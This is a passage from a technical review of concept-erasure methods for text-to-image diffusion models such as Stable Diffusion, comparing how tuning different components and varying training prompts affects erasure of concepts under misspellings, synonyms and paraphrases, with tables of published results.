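Another difficulty is that guidance doesn't amplify a change that affects the predictions with and without the prompt equally. In the earlier example, lowering only the prediction with the prompt by 0.2 took the guided value from 0.95 to −0.55. If the new weights respond only to the picture, they lower both predictions by 0.2, and the guided value is 0 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.75. At any one step, an edit that ignored the prompt would therefore push away from the concept much less than one tied to the name.

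### Finishing a half-made picture

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested fairly directly whether ESD-u changes the response to a half-formed object. They erased ten object classes and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then used the original model to start a picture of the erased concept and switched to the edited model after 5 or 10 of the 50 denoising steps. A classifier checked whether the concept appeared in the finished image.

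| Model that finished the picture | Concept present, after 5 original steps | Concept present, after 10 original steps | Accuracy on unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0% | 78.0% | not reported |
| ESD-x | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |

After five steps, the two versions of ESD differ by little more than the measurement uncertainty. After ten, when the picture is further along, the concept returns in 17 percentage points more of the ESD-x images but only about 4 points more of the ESD-u images. This would be expected if ESD-u had changed how the model handles the picture itself. General damage is unlikely to explain the gap, since the two versions did almost equally well on unrelated concepts.

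Even so, the ESD-u models finished the concept 47% as often as the original model did, compared with 70% for ESD-x. Lu and colleagues class both versions as "guidance-based avoidance", meaning that the model is steered away from the concept but can still draw it. They contrast this with methods that destroy the ability. When they used pictures of the concept to learn a new embedding that would bring it back, they succeeded in 31.8% of images with ESD-u and 65.9% with ESD-x.

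Another of their tests hid the centre of a picture and had the model fill it in. The classifier recognised the concept about equally often with ESD-u (68.5%) and ESD-x (69.1%), but its input also included the untouched surroundings. Within the hidden area alone, the filled-in content matched the concept's name less closely with ESD-u (CLIP score 23.9) than with ESD-x (26.8) or the original model (29.5).

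These tests support the second half of the mechanism, in which the altered weights act on familiar image features. They don't measure how often an ordinary description produces features similar enough to trigger the change.

ESD-u also changes far more weights than ESD-x. In *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024) attribute its wider effect partly to this difference, because each transformer block in the U-Net has one cross-attention module but several other modules, and the U-Net also has residual blocks. They and Gandikota and colleagues both found that ESD-u removed more nudity than ESD-x on prompts that often don't mention it. But with the same learning rate and number of steps, some of ESD-u's advantage could come from how many weights it changes rather than where they are.

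### The cost to other content

The ESD loss has no term that confines the change to the unwanted concept. If a castle tower produces features that overlap with those of a steeple, the formula above applies to the tower too. So the overlap that would extend an erasure to a new description can also damage pictures of other things.

Gandikota and colleagues measured this damage in their ten ESD-u models, one for each class in Imagenette, a set of easily recognised objects. The average falls in recognition, from 78.2% to 12.6% for the erased class and to 63.2% for the other nine, hide large differences between classes:

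| Erased class | Erased class, before and after | Share of the original rate | Other classes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6% → 0.4% | 0.4% | 75.8% → 49.4% |
| Golf ball | 97.4% → 5.8% | 6% | 76.1% → 65.6% |
| Garbage truck | 85.4% → 10.4% | 12% | 77.4% → 51.5% |
| Parachute | 98.0% → 23.8% | 24% | 76.0% → 65.4% |
| Church | 73.8% → 54.2% | 73% | 78.7% → 71.6% |

The erasure of French horns was the most complete and did the most damage to other classes, while the erasure of churches was the least complete and did the least damage. But completeness and damage were only loosely related. ESD-u erased golf balls more completely than garbage trucks and did less than half as much damage.

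Every test prompt contained the class name from training, so the experiment can't show whether ESD-u extends to new wording. The result for churches is still a problem for the argument, because the edit often failed even when the prompt used the name. Gandikota and colleagues found that it sometimes removed only distinctive details, such as the crosses on churches and the ribs of parachutes, and left the larger object in place. The edit might therefore do very little to block a description that leads to a plain stone building with a steeple.

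Stronger erasure does more damage to unrelated content. In models trained to erase nudity, raising the erasure strength $\eta$ from 1 to 3 removed only five percentage points more of the nudity cases but doubled the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects to 14%. General measures of image quality can fail to show this damage. On everyday captions, the ESD-u model with $\eta = 1$ had a slightly better FID than the original model (13.68 compared with 14.50), possibly because the real photographs used for comparison contain no nudity.

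The harm tends to fall on related concepts. Bui and colleagues generated 200 images per concept for a range of concepts, before and after an erasure, and compared how well the images matched their prompts. Erasing "nudity" damaged "women", "men" and "person" but had little effect on "bamboo". Erasing "garbage truck" damaged "boat", "car" and "bus". This pattern isn't limited to ESD-u, since Bui and colleagues' usual setup for objects tunes cross-attention.

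The Imagenette figures are best read as an early baseline. The ESD loss itself is still in use, and *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes it as a central building block of later fine-tuning methods, but developers have found ways to limit its side effects. Bui and colleagues' own method repeatedly searches for the concept $c_a$ that the edit is currently changing most, and penalises that change:

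$$\min_{\theta'} \max_{c_a}\; \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_n) \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_a) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_a) \rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the original and edited weights, $c_e$ is the concept to erase, $c_n$ is a neutral prompt such as "a photo", and $\lambda$ now sets the strength of the penalty. The first term moves the prediction for $c_e$ towards the one for $c_n$, and the second keeps the prediction for the most affected concept close to the original.

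For nudity, they tuned the same non-cross-attention weights as ESD-u. Their model produced exposed body parts in 3.64% of test images, compared with 5.32% for ESD-u, and had a better FID (15.52 compared with 17.14). The two methods use different erasing terms, so the penalty may not account for the whole improvement. But the result shows that changing the training objective can reduce both the unwanted content and the damage to image quality without tuning a different component.

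### Tuning the whole denoiser

Full-denoiser fine-tuning changes cross-attention as well as all the weights that ESD-u changes. Training can then satisfy a loss on the concept's name more easily, by changing how the denoiser processes that name while leaving its response to half-formed images mostly intact. Full fine-tuning could therefore extend less well to unseen prompts than ESD-u, despite changing more weights. Two experiments from 2023 compared full fine-tuning with narrower edits, but neither included ESD-u.

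In *Forget-Me-Not*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) reduce the attention that image positions give to the unwanted concept's tokens. The loss is the sum of the squared attention weights for those tokens, measured on noised pictures of the concept. They trained the entire U-Net in one version and only its cross-attention layers in another, with the same settings apart from the number of steps. Both versions could forget a concept, but tuning the entire U-Net tended to ruin the model's images in fewer steps. For broccoli, the model collapsed before it had finished forgetting the concept.

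Zhang, Wang and colleagues show this with sample images, not measurements. Some of the fragility may come from the shared settings, since a step at a given learning rate can change the output more when it updates many more weights. Kumari and colleagues chose a learning rate separately for each component. They used an effective rate for the full U-Net that was about a thirtieth of the one for cross-attention, and in their sample images both edits erased characters such as Nemo and R2D2 about equally well.

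Kumari and colleagues found that full fine-tuning worked best for removing memorised images. They tested it on eight captions known to produce near-copies of training pictures, including "Portrait of Tiger in black and white by Lukas Holas", and used a copy-detection network to count close matches. The average share of generated images that matched the memorised picture fell from 60.1% to 0.3%. For the caption of a video game trailer, it fell from 100% to zero.

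The reported match rates are for the original captions, which were among the training prompts. They show that full fine-tuning can almost eliminate a memorised picture when the model is given a prompt used in training. They don't show whether a new paraphrase would still produce the picture.

### Training without the name

Denoiser weights might learn to react to the name, and Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) raise a similar objection to ESD in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*. Because ESD's loss depends on the concept's name, they expect ESD to suppress the concept mainly when the prompt contains that name. They searched for embeddings that made the original model paint like Van Gogh, at various distances from the embedding of his name. An ESD model blocked the embeddings close to the name but still produced his style from those further away. Gandikota and colleagues recommend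 ESD-x for styles, however, so this result may not apply to ESD-u.

They also built a small model that draws handwritten digits, in which a prompt was a list of eight numbers, so that they could search the prompts systematically. In one edit, they trained the model to draw other digits when the prompt asked for a zero. They then tried five values for each of the eight numbers, 390,625 prompts in all, and found some that still produced a zero with very high probability.

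Their alternative first makes the model better at drawing the unwanted concept, then reverses the change. For Stable Diffusion, they fine-tuned the U-Net on pictures of the concept with an empty caption and subtracted the resulting change in weights:

$$\theta_{\text{erased}} = \theta_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{original}})$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit, and the difference in brackets is called a task vector. Because the caption is empty, training fits the weights to the pictures without tying them to a name. In the digit model, the same approach made zeros much less likely across the searched prompts.

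Lu and colleagues later tested task vectors. After the original model ran the first ten denoising steps, the edited model completed the erased concept in only 6.1% of images, compared with 36.9% for ESD-u. But its accuracy on unrelated concepts was lower, at 60.4% compared with 70.4%. Pham, Marshall and colleagues could reduce such damage by leaving some U-Net layers unedited, though the best layers to skip varied by concept.

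## The case that training prompts and objective matter more than location

The task-vector method, which trains on pictures with an empty caption, has a wider effect than full fine-tuning of the U-Net on a concept's name. Both change the same weights, so the difference comes from the training. Some researchers think that training matters more than location in general. In their view, a keyword is only one of many ways to ask for a concept, so an erasure trained on it will generalise poorly whichever component the developer tunes.

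The earlier approximation for one gradient step can express both positions. Added up over training prompts $q_1, q_2, \dots$, the change in the model's output for a new prompt $p$ is roughly

$$-\lambda \sum_i K(p, q_i)\, g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output for $q_i$, and $K(p, q_i) = J(p)J(q_i)^T$ measures how similarly the two prompts depend on the tuned weights. The component determines $K$, the developer chooses the prompts $q_i$, and the objective determines $g_i$. If $K$ is small for a name and a description in every component, the obvious remedy is to add training prompts closer to the description.

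To support their "narrow point estimate" criticism, Pham and colleagues added random noise to the embedding of the prompt "nudity" in the original model. Without noise, a detector flagged 100 images as unsafe. It still flagged 91 at a noise ratio of 0.3 and 48 at 0.5. The concept therefore occupies a region of embedding space around its name, and keyword training covers only one point in that region.

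Noise covers only the area near the name, though, and other wordings may be farther away. In *CRCE*, Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025) measured distances between CLIP's vectors and found "dog" closer to "cat" (0.419) than to "guide dog" (0.539). Pushing away everything near "dog", over an area wide enough to include "guide dog", would therefore also push away "cat".

Erasure trained on a single prompt can still extend partly to prompts with different wording. Gandikota and colleagues trained ESD-x on descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "A famous landmark of Paris", and tested it on prompts that named the tower. The tower appeared in 79 of 100 images from the original model and in an average of 38 from the edited models, 48% as many.

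### Keeping the name and varying the scene

Pham and colleagues' remedy is Diversified Unlearning, which they published in March 2026 as an addition to existing methods. It places the concept in a range of everyday contexts and gives the anchor the same context:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c + c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c + c_a) \rVert^2$$

If the context $c$ is "waving", the concept $c_e$ is "Barack Obama" and the anchor $c_a$ is "a man", the model learns to treat "Barack Obama waving" as "a man waving". ChatGPT writes the contexts, and a recognition model screens out prompts that don't reliably produce the concept. Most runs used 20 prompts per concept. Every prompt contains the concept's name, so the training covers new compositions but no synonyms or descriptions. In this respect the prompts resemble the varied captions Kumari and colleagues used in 2023.

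Methods that solve directly for key and value matrices need a different version, because remapping every vector in "Barack Obama waving" would also damage "waving". For these methods, Pham and colleagues change only the vectors at the name's tokens, mixing 99.9% of the original with 0.1% of related phrases such as "a man". Using random noise instead of those phrases erased ten celebrities about equally well and did less damage to others, so the phrases' meaning seems to contribute little in this version.

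The main test involved erasing ten celebrities at once. The prompts ranged from a celebrity's name alone to busy scenes with other people. A vision-language model rated how closely the person in each image resembled a reference photograph, with scores converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Erased celebrities: keyword → diversified | Other celebrities: keyword → diversified |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.8 → 5.5 | 31.7 → 46.2 |
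| AP (Bui and colleagues' method) | 13.6 → 6.1 | 15.0 → 51.2 |
| AGE | 18.8 → 12.6 | 7.0 → 12.6 |
| ACE | 29.5 → 13.5 | 76.7 → 75.1 |
| UCE | 4.5 → 2.8 | 31.4 → 24.4 |

Resemblance to the erased celebrities fell for all five methods. For ESD, AP and AGE, other celebrities also became more recognisable, so general damage can't explain the drop for those three. A handful of contexts was enough when Pham and colleagues erased only the actor Henry Cavill with ESD. The score fell from 8.2 with the keyword to 0.35 with five contexts and 0.05 with 20, and 50 brought no further improvement. Very elaborate scenes made erasure worse, probably because the other people and objects in them weakened the training signal about Cavill.

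A test on five object classes shows more clearly where the improvement occurs. By Pham and colleagues' measure, the original model drew the object in every image, so the failure rates after erasure are also shares of the original rate. With keyword training, the object still appeared after ESD in 7% of images from plain prompts such as "Image of Cassette Player" and 36% of images from prompts that put the object in a scene. With diversified training, the rates were 31% and 14%. Erasure improved on the kind of prompt that training now covered and became considerably worse on the plain name.

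Diversified training had mixed effects on prompts that leave out the name. Pham and colleagues erased the video-game character Mario, then prompted the models for a short, stocky Italian plumber with a red hat and blue overalls in the Mushroom Kingdom. Diversified training reduced Mario's score with AP (38.1 to 33.8) and AGE (15.4 to 9.4), but raised it with ESD (48.5 to 59.1), UCE (77.3 to 84.6) and ACE (1.4 to 5.3). The test used one description of one character, so small differences mean little. But scores among the keyword-trained models ranged from 1.4 to 77.3, a much larger spread than any effect of the added contexts.

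The nudity results are harder to interpret because the tuned component may have changed along with the prompts. Pham and colleagues tuned cross-attention in these runs, whereas earlier work usually tuned the other weights. On I2P, diversified training reduced the number of exposed body parts from 377 to 212 with ESD and from 355 to 172 with AP. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reported the same count for the original model as Pham and colleagues, 743, but only 139 for ESD with its published settings, which for nudity are ESD-u and a single keyword. Comparisons between papers are risky, but this one suggests that keyword training in the non-cross-attention weights removed more nudity than varied training in cross-attention.

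### Changing the text and keeping the weights

Gandikota and colleagues provide a comparison in which the component certainly stayed the same. They trained one ESD-u model on "nudity" and another on a list of 20 terms that included "violence", "blood", "suicide", "theft" and "cruelty" as well as "nudity". Both used $\eta = 1$. They then generated images from I2P prompts and recorded the proportion that either of two classifiers flagged:

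| Content | Original model | Trained on "nudity" | Trained on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Violence | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Shocking | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.16 |

The longer prompt reduced shocking content to 31% of its original rate, compared with 79% for the shorter prompt. Raising the erasure strength worked less well than lengthening the prompt, since a model trained on "nudity" with $\eta = 10$ still scored 0.27.

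This is strong evidence that the training text determines which content an edit removes, but weaker evidence about new wordings, because violence and nudity are different concepts. The difference between a new concept and a new wording is less clear for broad categories. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) treats violence as a concept with several forms, such as bloodshed, gunfights and riots, and an edit trained on one of them may well miss the others.

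Xue and colleagues trained on true alternatives to the concept's name as well as the name itself. For each of 50 objects, characters and celebrities, ChatGPT listed 15 synonyms, subtypes or descriptions, ten for training and five for testing. They started from ESD-x because fine-tuning the full U-Net had damaged too many related concepts in early trials. Their loss, CRCE, moves each alternative towards ESD's target for the name, giving more weight to closer matches, and penalises changes to similar concepts, such as "mule" when erasing "horse".

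On the held-out expressions, the rate of producing the erased concept, as a share of the original model's rate, fell from 44% to 29% for objects and from 60% to 7% for celebrities, but hardly changed for characters (26% to 25%). Similar concepts that should survive became more recognisable in all three groups. Some of the held-out expressions for objects, such as "wild horse", still contain the concept's name. The celebrity figures are less reliable because the original model produced the right person only 18% of the time.

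Adding synonyms to the training set helps, but the benefit depends heavily on how the loss uses them. The objective accounted for much of the improvement on objects. With equal weights on all the alternatives, the model still drew the object for 36.0% of held-out prompts, compared with 39.9% for ESD-x and 26.3% for the full method. The number of alternatives and protected concepts in each update also mattered. Xue and colleagues tried 16 combinations, and four did worse than ESD-x.

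Other researchers have varied the anchor. *EraseFlow* (2025) compares anchor prompts for erasing nudity and reports that prompts close to the concept, such as "A shirtless man", worked poorly, while neutral or opposite prompts erased more. *TILDE* (2026) uses a language model to write short prompts that show the concept in different settings, and others that show related concepts without it.

### The pictures used in training

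The objective can matter a lot even when the captions stay the same. After Kumari and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style by tuning cross-attention with their standard loss, the prompt "starry night painting" still worked. That loss compares the predictions for the anchor and target prompts on noised pictures of ordinary paintings. A variant makes the same comparison on noised pictures in Van Gogh's style. This approximates the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages over the target's images instead of the anchor's. In their sample images, the variant removed famous paintings as well as the general style.

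The formula for a linear layer suggests a possible explanation. An update to a key or value matrix affects "starry night painting" in proportion to the overlap between its text vectors and those of the training captions. That overlap is the same for both losses, but the gradient $g$ differs because the standard loss computes it on ordinary paintings and the variant computes it on Van Gogh's swirls. Since "starry night painting" also produces swirls, a correction learned on them should fit that prompt better.

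The original model's Van Gogh pictures may also have included some that looked like *The Starry Night*, in which case the test was less new than its wording suggests. The variant was only slightly better for styles overall, and it did more damage to similar concepts when erasing characters and other instances. Kumari and colleagues also found a simpler solution, erasing "starry night painting" as a further target, which works once someone has noticed the gap.

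### Training against rewordings

Huang and colleagues' method, Receler, searches for such gaps during training. It leaves the original weights alone and inserts a small module, the eraser, after each cross-attention layer. These modules add 0.37% to the U-Net's parameters and train on the ESD target. Between updates, Receler learns a set of vectors $e_{\text{adv}}$ that bring the concept back when appended to the name's embedding $e_c$:

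$$\min_{e_{\text{adv}}}\; \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, [e_c; e_{\text{adv}}], t) - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, e_c, t) \rVert^2$$

The eraser then trains on the extended prompt, and the two steps alternate. A separate penalty applies when the eraser changes parts of the picture that have low attention to the concept's name.

To test the method, they erased ten object classes, one per model, and had ChatGPT write 50 paraphrased prompts for each. Many don't mention the class, such as one for "airplane" that describes a stealth bomber over a desert. An object detector found the object in 87.9% of the original model's images. Huang and colleagues then added the parts of their method one at a time:

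| What they trained | Object detected | Share of the original rate | Other objects detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, ESD loss | 39.4% | 45% | 75.2% |
| Eraser, ESD loss | 34.9% | 40% | 77.4% |
| Eraser with the penalty | 26.3% | 30% | 79.8% |
| Eraser with learned prompts | 20.9% | 24% | 76.2% |
| Eraser with both | 17.6% | 20% | 82.1% |

Fine-tuning the eraser instead of the whole model lowered detection by 4.5 percentage points. Adding learned prompts, with the eraser unchanged, lowered it by 14 points. The penalty lowered it by 8.6 points without any added prompts.

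This is the best evidence that training matters more than location, because it measures both kinds of change on the same paraphrases. But it compares only two locations, and neither is the text encoder or the key and value matrices.

Huang and colleagues' results give little support to their expectation that edits to the key and value matrices would be especially vulnerable to rephrasing. They compared UCE, which edits those matrices, with ESD, whose published settings for objects tune the other weights. With simple prompts that named the object, it still appeared in 17.1% of images for both methods. With paraphrased prompts, it appeared in 42.4% of images for UCE and 39.9% for ESD. The two methods also use different objectives, which could hide an effect of location, and these averages combine classes where UCE did much better with classes where ESD did.

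### What location still limits

Better training prompts can't extend erasure to new wording if the model doesn't use the tuned weights to process it. A token embedding is the extreme case, because $K$ is zero for any prompt without the token, however many training prompts are added. Kumari and colleagues' results fit this. They trained the embedding and cross-attention on the same varied captions with the same loss, and both edits removed characters such as Grumpy Cat when the prompt spelled the name correctly. Small misspellings brought the characters back much more readily after the embedding edit than after the cross-attention edit.

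For the other components, $K$ is rarely exactly zero, so the limit is a matter of degree. Gandikota and colleagues also trained ESD-x and ESD-u on "nudity" at the same strength, $\eta = 3$. For sexual content, the proportion of flagged images was 0.23 with ESD-x and 0.12 with ESD-u. The list of 20 terms had made no difference to sexual content. So the choice of weights had more effect than the choice of words on nudity, the concept both models were trained to erase, but less effect on violence.

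*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes training the text encoder and training the denoiser as "equally effective". The AdvUnlearn experiments on nudity contradict this, at least for optimised attacks. Moving AdvUnlearn from the U-Net to the text encoder stopped far more attacks than replacing the ESD objective within the U-Net did, so location mattered more than the objective in those experiments. In Receler's tests on paraphrases, the training prompts mattered more than location.

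Comparisons between complete methods can't resolve this conflict. For instance, TEA edits the encoder and resists attacks well, but it also trains on generated prompt pairs, while ESD and UCE use keywords.

To separate the explanations, researchers could train each component with the same objective on each of three prompt sets: the name alone, the name in varied scenes, and a mixture of synonyms and descriptions. They would adjust the runs until all of them erased the plain name equally well and did equal damage to unrelated concepts. They would then test each model on wordings that no run had used and compare how often the concept still appeared, as a share of its original rate.

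If training prompts matter more, the shares should fall as the prompt set becomes more varied, and the components should give similar results for any one set. If location matters more, the gaps between components should remain even with the most varied set. The result could also be mixed, with varied prompts helping much more in some components than in others. The researchers could also test the objective's role by repeating the whole grid with Kumari and colleagues' two losses, using the same captions for both.

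## Misspellings and synonyms of the name

The misspelling test by Kumari and colleagues is a small part of the experiment that could separate these explanations, because their models differed only in which component was tuned. A misspelling is a mild kind of unseen prompt, since the user means the name in the training captions and gets only a letter or two wrong, but the embedding edit still failed to erase the concept when the name was misspelled.

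### How a misspelled name reaches the denoiser

CLIP's tokeniser starts with single characters and joins neighbouring pieces in a fixed order of priority, based on how often those pieces occur together in text. A common word ends up as one token, while an unusual string usually remains split into two or more. Suppose "Snoopy" is a single token and "Snopy" is split into "sno" and "py". The lookup table then returns two embeddings for the misspelling, and neither is the embedding of "Snoopy".

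The misspelled prompt "Snopy" may still produce a picture of Snoopy if the encoder's layers combine "sno" and "py" into text vectors close to those for "Snoopy". If the original model draws the cartoon dog when given "Snopy", the vectors are close enough.

The result after erasure depends on what the developer tuned. An edit to the embedding of "Snoopy" cannot affect a prompt that contains only "sno" and "py", so the rate stays at 100% of the original, however well the edit works on the correct spelling. The edit can have a partial effect when the misspelling leaves one tuned token intact, as "Grumpy Catt" leaves "grumpy".

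An edit to the key and value matrices in cross-attention affects "Snopy" to the extent that its vectors resemble those for "Snoopy", according to the overlap calculation for a linear layer. The same resemblance makes the original model draw Snoopy from the misspelling, so a misspelling that works well on the original model is also likely to trigger the edit.

The text encoder's first block receives "sno" and "py" before later layers have combined them, so an edit there could depend more on spelling than an edit near the end of the encoder.

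### One objective, three components

Kumari and colleagues tested four characters (Grumpy Cat, Snoopy, Nemo and R2D2) and the styles of four artists (Van Gogh, Salvador Dalí, Claude Monet and the illustrator Greg Rutkowski). They applied their standard loss to the token embeddings, to the key and value matrices, or to the full U-Net.

They generated 200 images per concept from ten prompts and measured CLIP score and CLIP accuracy. The CLIP score measures how closely each image matches the concept's name. CLIP accuracy is the proportion of images that CLIP places closer to the target's name, such as "Grumpy Cat", than to the anchor's, such as "cat". Lower is better on both. For the spelling test, they wanted misspellings that still produced the character in the original model, because a misspelling that already failed there would have made every edit look successful.

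When the prompt spelled the name correctly, tuning the embedding worked as well as, or slightly better than, tuning cross-attention. Both edits took effect early in training, and the embedding edit did a little less damage to related concepts, such as other breeds of cat. When the name was misspelled, the character came back after the embedding edit but stayed suppressed after the cross-attention edit.

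The embedding probably did not fail because of too little training. Kumari and colleagues used the learning rate that worked best for each component, and the embedding's effective rate was five times that of cross-attention. A developer could add "Snopy" to the captions, but that would protect against only one of many misspellings, and it would also change "sno" and "py" in every other word that contains them.

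The size of the difference is harder to establish because Kumari and colleagues published the spelling results as sample images and as curves over the course of training, each averaged over four concepts, without a table of rates. The curves include full U-Net fine-tuning, but the written analysis compares only the embedding and cross-attention edits on misspellings. Full fine-tuning also changes the key and value matrices, so it doesn't have the embedding edit's built-in weakness. That alone doesn't show that it is as robust as tuning only those matrices.

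The experiment kept the text encoder's layers frozen throughout, so despite the label "Embedding", it isn't evidence against editing the encoder as a whole. TEA, AdvUnlearn and ReFACT all change those layers, which process "Snopy" as well as "Snoopy". The experiment shows that erasure needs to change weights that also process misspelled prompts. Both cross-attention and the encoder's layers contain such weights, but Kumari and colleagues tested only cross-attention.

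In a later reproduction, *Unmasking the Veil*, Garg and Tiwari (2024) retrained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Kumari and colleagues' method but did not repeat the spelling test, so their work neither confirms nor contradicts its result. Their additional prompts described the concepts instead. They listed the same three choices of component, confirmed that the standard loss erases more quickly than an alternative in the original paper, and tracked CLIP scores for the erased concepts and for ten surrounding ones.

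### From a description back to the name

Unlike a misspelling, a synonym is a word with its own associations. "Aircraft", for example, appeared in many of CLIP's training captions. A synonym may also be broader or narrower than the erased name, or have other meanings, as "rig" does when used as a synonym for "truck". Its text vectors are therefore less likely than a misspelling's to lie close to those for the name, so synonyms are a harder test for any edit that acts on text.

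In an early test, Gandikota and colleagues erased paraphrases and then prompted with the name, which is an unusual order. They applied ESD-x to five expressions for the Eiffel Tower, including "Parisian Iron Lady" and "The metallic lacework giant of Paris", then tested prompts that used the tower's ordinary name, such as "A musician playing in front of the Eiffel Tower". As mentioned earlier, these models reduced the count from 79 to an average of 38.

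Gandikota and colleagues conclude that ESD doesn't overfit to particular words but "responds to their underlying meaning". The result at least shows that cross-attention edits can affect more than the words used in training. Most of the five expressions share no important word with "Eiffel Tower", although one contains "tower".

But about half of the towers still appeared, which is a lot for an edit that is supposed to follow meaning. It's also unclear how much of the reduction was specific to the Eiffel Tower. An edit trained on "A famous landmark of Paris" might weaken Notre-Dame and the Arc de Triomphe just as much, and Gandikota and colleagues give no counts for other landmarks. They also don't give separate figures for the five expressions, so one very effective phrase could account for much of the average. They tried the more usual direction too, erasing the name and testing on synonymous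 prompts, but report only that the results were similar.

### Ten classes and thirty synonyms

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, ran a larger test in the usual direction, from class name to synonyms. They erased the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, training one model per class, and tested each model on the class name and three synonyms. The synonyms for "airplane" were "aircraft", "plane" and "jet", and those for "cat" were "feline", "kitty" and "housecat". Every prompt had the form "a photo of the cat". They generated 200 images for each word and classified them with CLIP.

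The original model produced a recognisable example of the class in 98.6% of images prompted with its name and 83.6% of those prompted with a synonym. The shares below are each method's average divided by the corresponding rate. The last column gives the recognition rate for the nine classes that were not meant to be erased, which was 99% in the original model.

| Method | What it changes | Share for the name | Share for synonyms | Other classes recognised |
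|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | Cross-attention keys and values | 9% | 13% | 97% |
| ESD-u | Non-cross-attention weights | 19% | 19% | 87% |
| UCE | Cross-attention keys and values | 14% | 28% | 98% |
| ESD-x | Cross-attention | 27% | 38% | 97% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | No weights; steers the sampler | 85% | 81% | 99% |
| Forget-Me-Not | Cross-attention or the full U-Net | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Concept Ablation | Cross-attention keys and values | 100% | 100% | 99% |

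Concept Ablation, Kumari and colleagues' method, failed to erase even the names, so its results can't show whether erasure extends to synonyms. It may have failed because of the task, since a class such as "airplane" has no obvious broader category to serve as an anchor. Forget-Me-Not also failed to erase the names.

The two versions of ESD offer the best evidence about the effect of the fine-tuned component, since they use the same objective and train on the same class names. With ESD-x, the share rises from 27% for the names to 38% for the synonyms, while with ESD-u it stays at 19%. This is the result to expect from Gandikota and colleagues' argument for ESD-u.

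Part of ESD-u's lead comes from stronger erasure overall, however, and the results for individual classes help to separate the two effects:

| Erased class | ESD-x: name → synonyms | ESD-u: name → synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 34% → 34% | 8% → 6% |
| Automobile | 62% → 77% | 32% → 42% |
| Bird | 19% → 42% | 13% → 22% |
| Cat | 13% → 22% | 12% → 14% |

Cats are the most useful case because the two versions erased the name almost equally well. On synonyms, ESD-x left 22% and ESD-u left 14%. For birds, the gap between the versions widened from 6 points on the name to 20 on the synonyms. The gap did not widen for airplanes, since the synonyms worked about as well as the name in both versions.

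ESD-u also did more damage to the other nine classes, lowering their recognition from 99% to 87% on average, while ESD-x lowered it only to 97%. We can roughly correct for this by dividing each synonym share by the proportion of the other classes' recognition that survived, which gives 22% for ESD-u and 38% for ESD-x. Most of the gap remains, so a general loss of quality doesn't explain it. But the correction assumes equal damage to all content, and an edit may do more harm to things that resemble the erased class. As in earlier comparisons, ESD-u also changes many more weights.

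### Reaching synonyms through cross-attention

MACE complicates the case for ESD-u because it changes only the key and value matrices, yet it erased synonyms more completely than ESD-u and did much less damage to the other classes. Lu, Wang and colleagues did not train it on any synonyms.

Other researchers shared Farashah and colleagues' concern about the traces a concept leaves in the vectors of other words. When they replaced the text vector at "puppy" with the one at the end of the prompt, the model still drew a puppy. Earlier methods that focus on the name's own tokens can miss these traces.

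MACE deals with the surrounding words first. It takes a prompt that contains "airplane" and a copy in which a generic word, such as "sky", stands in its place. It then solves for a new key matrix:

$$\min_{W_K'} \sum_i \lVert W_K' e_i^{f} - W_K e_i^{g} \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_j \lVert W_K' e_j^{p} - W_K e_j^{p} \rVert^2$$

Here $e_i^f$ is the text vector of a surrounding word in the "airplane" prompt, $e_i^g$ is the vector of the same word in the "sky" prompt, and the vectors $e_j^p$ come from ordinary captions whose effect should stay the same. The first sum makes "photo" next to "airplane" act like "photo" next to "sky". The second sum, weighted by $\lambda_1$, limits changes to other prompts. The same procedure gives a new value matrix. The problem is a least-squares fit, so it has an exact solution and needs no gradient steps.

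The second stage deals with the name itself. Lu, Wang and colleagues generate eight pictures of the concept and use a segmentation model to mark where it appears. They then use 50 updates to train a small addition to the key and value matrices that reduces the attention those areas give to the name's tokens. To protect related concepts, they train mostly on later denoising steps, when the specific object or person emerges.

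MACE's first stage may explain why its erasure extends to synonyms. In "a photo of the airplane" and "a photo of the aircraft", the vectors at the two nouns can differ considerably. The end-of-text vectors, which CLIP's training matches with images, may be more alike because the two captions suit the same images. An edit that neutralises the traces of "airplane" in later positions could therefore also neutralise those of "aircraft".

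This explanation is plausible but untested. When Lu, Wang and colleagues removed parts of MACE to see what each contributed, they measured erasure on the names of 100 celebrities and didn't test synonyms. They also trained MACE on varied prompts that GPT-4 wrote around the erased concept, so some of its advantage over ESD may come from those prompts.

Among the methods that clearly erased the class names, those that edit cross-attention left 13% to 38% of the original rate on synonyms, a range wider than the gap between ESD-x and ESD-u. So the choice of weights affects how well erasure extends to synonyms, but a developer who tunes only cross-attention can do better than ESD-u by changing the training.

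UCE's cross-attention edits covered synonyms unevenly. After it erased "cat", the share was 2% for the name and 3% for the synonyms. After it erased "automobile", the share was 5% for the name but 49% for "car", "vehicle" and "motorcar" together. UCE maps the text vectors of the target onto those of another concept, so its effect on synonyms depends on how closely the encoder associates them with the target. "Car" is much more common than "automobile", and the encoder may represent it more independently. A developer could improve coverage of synonyms by erasing the most common name.

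### EraseBench

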